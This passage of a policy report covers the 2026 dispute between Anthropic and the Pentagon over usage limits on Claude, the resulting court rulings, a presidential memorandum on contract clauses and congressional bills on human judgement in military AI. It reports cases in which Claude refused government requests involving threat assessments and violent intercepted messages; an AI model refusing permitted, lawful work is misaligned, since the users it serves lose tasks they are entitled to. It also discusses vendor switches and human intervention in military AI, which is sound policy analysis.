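These figures show that the Pentagon has few people whose main job is to ask how carefully officers check targets, but they don't measure how careful the officers are. The department has also changed what it means by "Responsible AI". Under the January strategy, according to GAO, the term means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. By that definition, a model is less responsible if its supplier forbids a lawful military use, however well the supplier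 has tested it.

### Who could set a stricter limit

A commander can impose most of the seven measures by order, since rules of engagement may be stricter than the law of war. The defence secretary can impose them across the department, and is already responsible for the promised update of Directive 3000.09. Congress can require them by statute. In 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, also tried to keep a limit in its contract.

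National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

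Anthropic justified the second ban by arguing that the best current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, as PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not rule out fully autonomous weapons permanently. In a statement in late February, he wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

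Language models are known to invent facts, which supports his caution, but no public test shows how often a leading model acting on its own would attack the wrong target. The claim also does not settle whether a person would do better. A fair trial would compare a model and a person on the same targets, and the result could differ between stopping a missile and striking a house.

The ban was much narrower than many accounts of the dispute imply. It allowed Claude to sift intelligence and flag possible targets for a person to approve, which Lyngaas's sources say Claude did in the Iran war. An officer could have approved 60 of Claude's suggestions an hour without breaking Anthropic's terms.

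Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human involvement. On his account, the two sides largely agreed on what the Pentagon should do next but disagreed about who should decide, and whether the Pentagon could change its mind later without asking a company.

### Sanctions and lawsuits

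On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

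Hegseth acted under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The outcomes differ partly because the statutes do.

| Court | What the statute covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 |
| Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. | Sabotage or other manipulation of a product by "any person" | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

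In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not become an adversary by enforcing a contract in good faith. She also found that the government had punished the company for its speech. She wrote that the government's actions "were based on a desire to make a public example out of ...", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

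The appeals court read the broader statute to cover training a model to refuse certain tasks, because such training manipulates how the product works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but rejected its claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

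The court decided that the Pentagon could reasonably fear losing a lawful use of Claude when it needed one. It did not have to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. The evidence included cases in which Claude had refused government requests, some of them about threat assessments and intercepted messages describing violence. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after deployment. The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

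Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, which could put the case before the full court. Its supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). News coverage had reported no decision by late November. The appeals court's ruling stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, although other federal agencies may still use it.

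OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand in a different form. The contract wording it published in February lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, so this clause adds little to the existing restrictions. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. If that is right, the clause may matter more once the Pentagon publishes its update.

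### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company who decides how an army may use the company's tools. A new owner may also change a supplier's terms. And a commander who has built a defence around a model needs to know that it will respond when missiles are in the air. Claude's refusals give some support to this worry, since intelligence work routinely involves reading violent messages.

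Anthropic's side can answer that it offered a product on stated terms, that the Pentagon was free to buy another, and that it never asked to govern the army. Manufacturers routinely state the limits of a product's safe use, and a buyer who wants to exceed them usually looks elsewhere or accepts the risk. An open restriction is also easier to plan around than an undisclosed weakness. The company argues that the appeals court has turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. A supplier that expects punishment for saying its product is not reliable enough for a particular use might not disclose the next fault it finds.

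The veto could be a term agreed before the sale or a switch that the company can use afterwards. A switch is far more dangerous, because the company could use it during a battle, whereas a commander can plan around a known term. The Pentagon has a strong case against a switch, but it dropped the claim that Anthropic had one for the deployed government version. Its case against a known term is weaker, and it could have addressed that concern by not renewing the contract, without barring Anthropic from everyone else's defence work.

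Even so, a supplier is poorly placed to protect human judgement in targeting. Once its model runs on a classified network, it may not see what the officer sees, how long they take or how many targets are on the list. It can forbid a category of weapon but can't make an officer think for ten minutes. If a supplier refuses, the Pentagon can replace it with another it has approved. Suppliers know most about how their models fail, so a duty to disclose test results and known faults would use that knowledge without letting them decide policy.

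### The memorandum's contract clauses

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed in June, requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim slightly differently, as stopping anyone from doing these things "without prior approval" to a system that troops depend on.

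A contract may let a developer modify its system with prior approval or forbid it from modifying the system at all, and the difference affects repairs. Suppose the developer discovers that its model confuses the date of a photograph with the date of a database entry. Under the first contract, it can send a correction once approved. Under the second, government engineers must install the correction themselves. Both contracts stop a company from silently altering a model during a war, which also protects officers who have learned how the current version behaves.

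It is less clear whether the clause forbids a usage limit like Anthropic's. Training a model to refuse a task arguably prevents that use, but the company may be unable to prevent any use after delivery. Nguyen and Horowitz see the dispute as being about both who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. They think the clause settles the first question in the government's favour, while the memorandum leaves the rules on weapons to the revised directive.

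Agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government. Waivers for systems essential to a mission last at most a year. The memorandum also encourages agencies to bring in several rival suppliers quickly, so that none of them can hold up an operation. This weakens any single company's veto, but it gives testers more models to examine.

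If suppliers cannot restrict how the Pentagon uses a model, the government has to set the restrictions. Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote on 21 September that recent events had raised their concern that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance, Military Times reports.

### Action in Congress

The most important proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence act. It largely follows a bill that Coons and Reed introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main text.

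| Proposal | Main provision on military AI | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Human judgement, a way to stop the system, records and testing | Committee approved it 18–9 in June; blocked on the Senate floor |
| House defence bill | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | House passed it 219–206 on 22 July |
| Coons–Reed bill | Basis of the Senate committee's text | Largely included in the committee's bill |
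| Kelly–Subramanyam bill | Rules on autonomous weapons and military AI | Substantial parts included in the committee's bill |
| Gillibrand bill | Ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons | Introduced separately on 2 June; ban not in the committee's bill |

The Senate text would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger than Directive 3000.09's requirement that a weapon's design allow such judgement, because it concerns what people do. Arms Control Today describes how the text also makes the phrase more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data. The Pentagon must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses.

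The records could be the most useful part, because investigators of another case like Minab could use them to find out whether an algorithm or a person had proposed the target, and why. But a log of the software's logic need not include the officer's reasons or how long the officer spent on the decision, and the provisions described set no minimum for either. An officer who had a stop button but received 60 recommendations an hour would still be unable to check most of them.

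The draft does not require a person to authorise each attack. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It would also make the directive's existing review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement, so a future defence secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. Campaigners for meaningful human control would find this inadequate, but the law would bind the Pentagon more firmly than a supplier's contract or an official's assurance.

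The House's reporting programme would cover AI problems in development, testing, purchasing and operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It could reveal patterns that no single unit would notice. But its value depends on people recognising that something went wrong. An officer who wrongly believes a strike hit a command post, for example, would not report the error.

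Neither bill is law. In July the Senate voted 50–46 in favour of debating its version, but it needed 60 votes to begin. The two chambers were still trying to agree on a defence act after the November elections. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the outcome uncertain, mainly because of disagreements over total spending and renewed military action against Iran. If the chambers don't agree before this Congress ends, Coons and Reed will have to reintroduce their provisions. The Democrats' new majorities may not be large enough to override a presidential veto.
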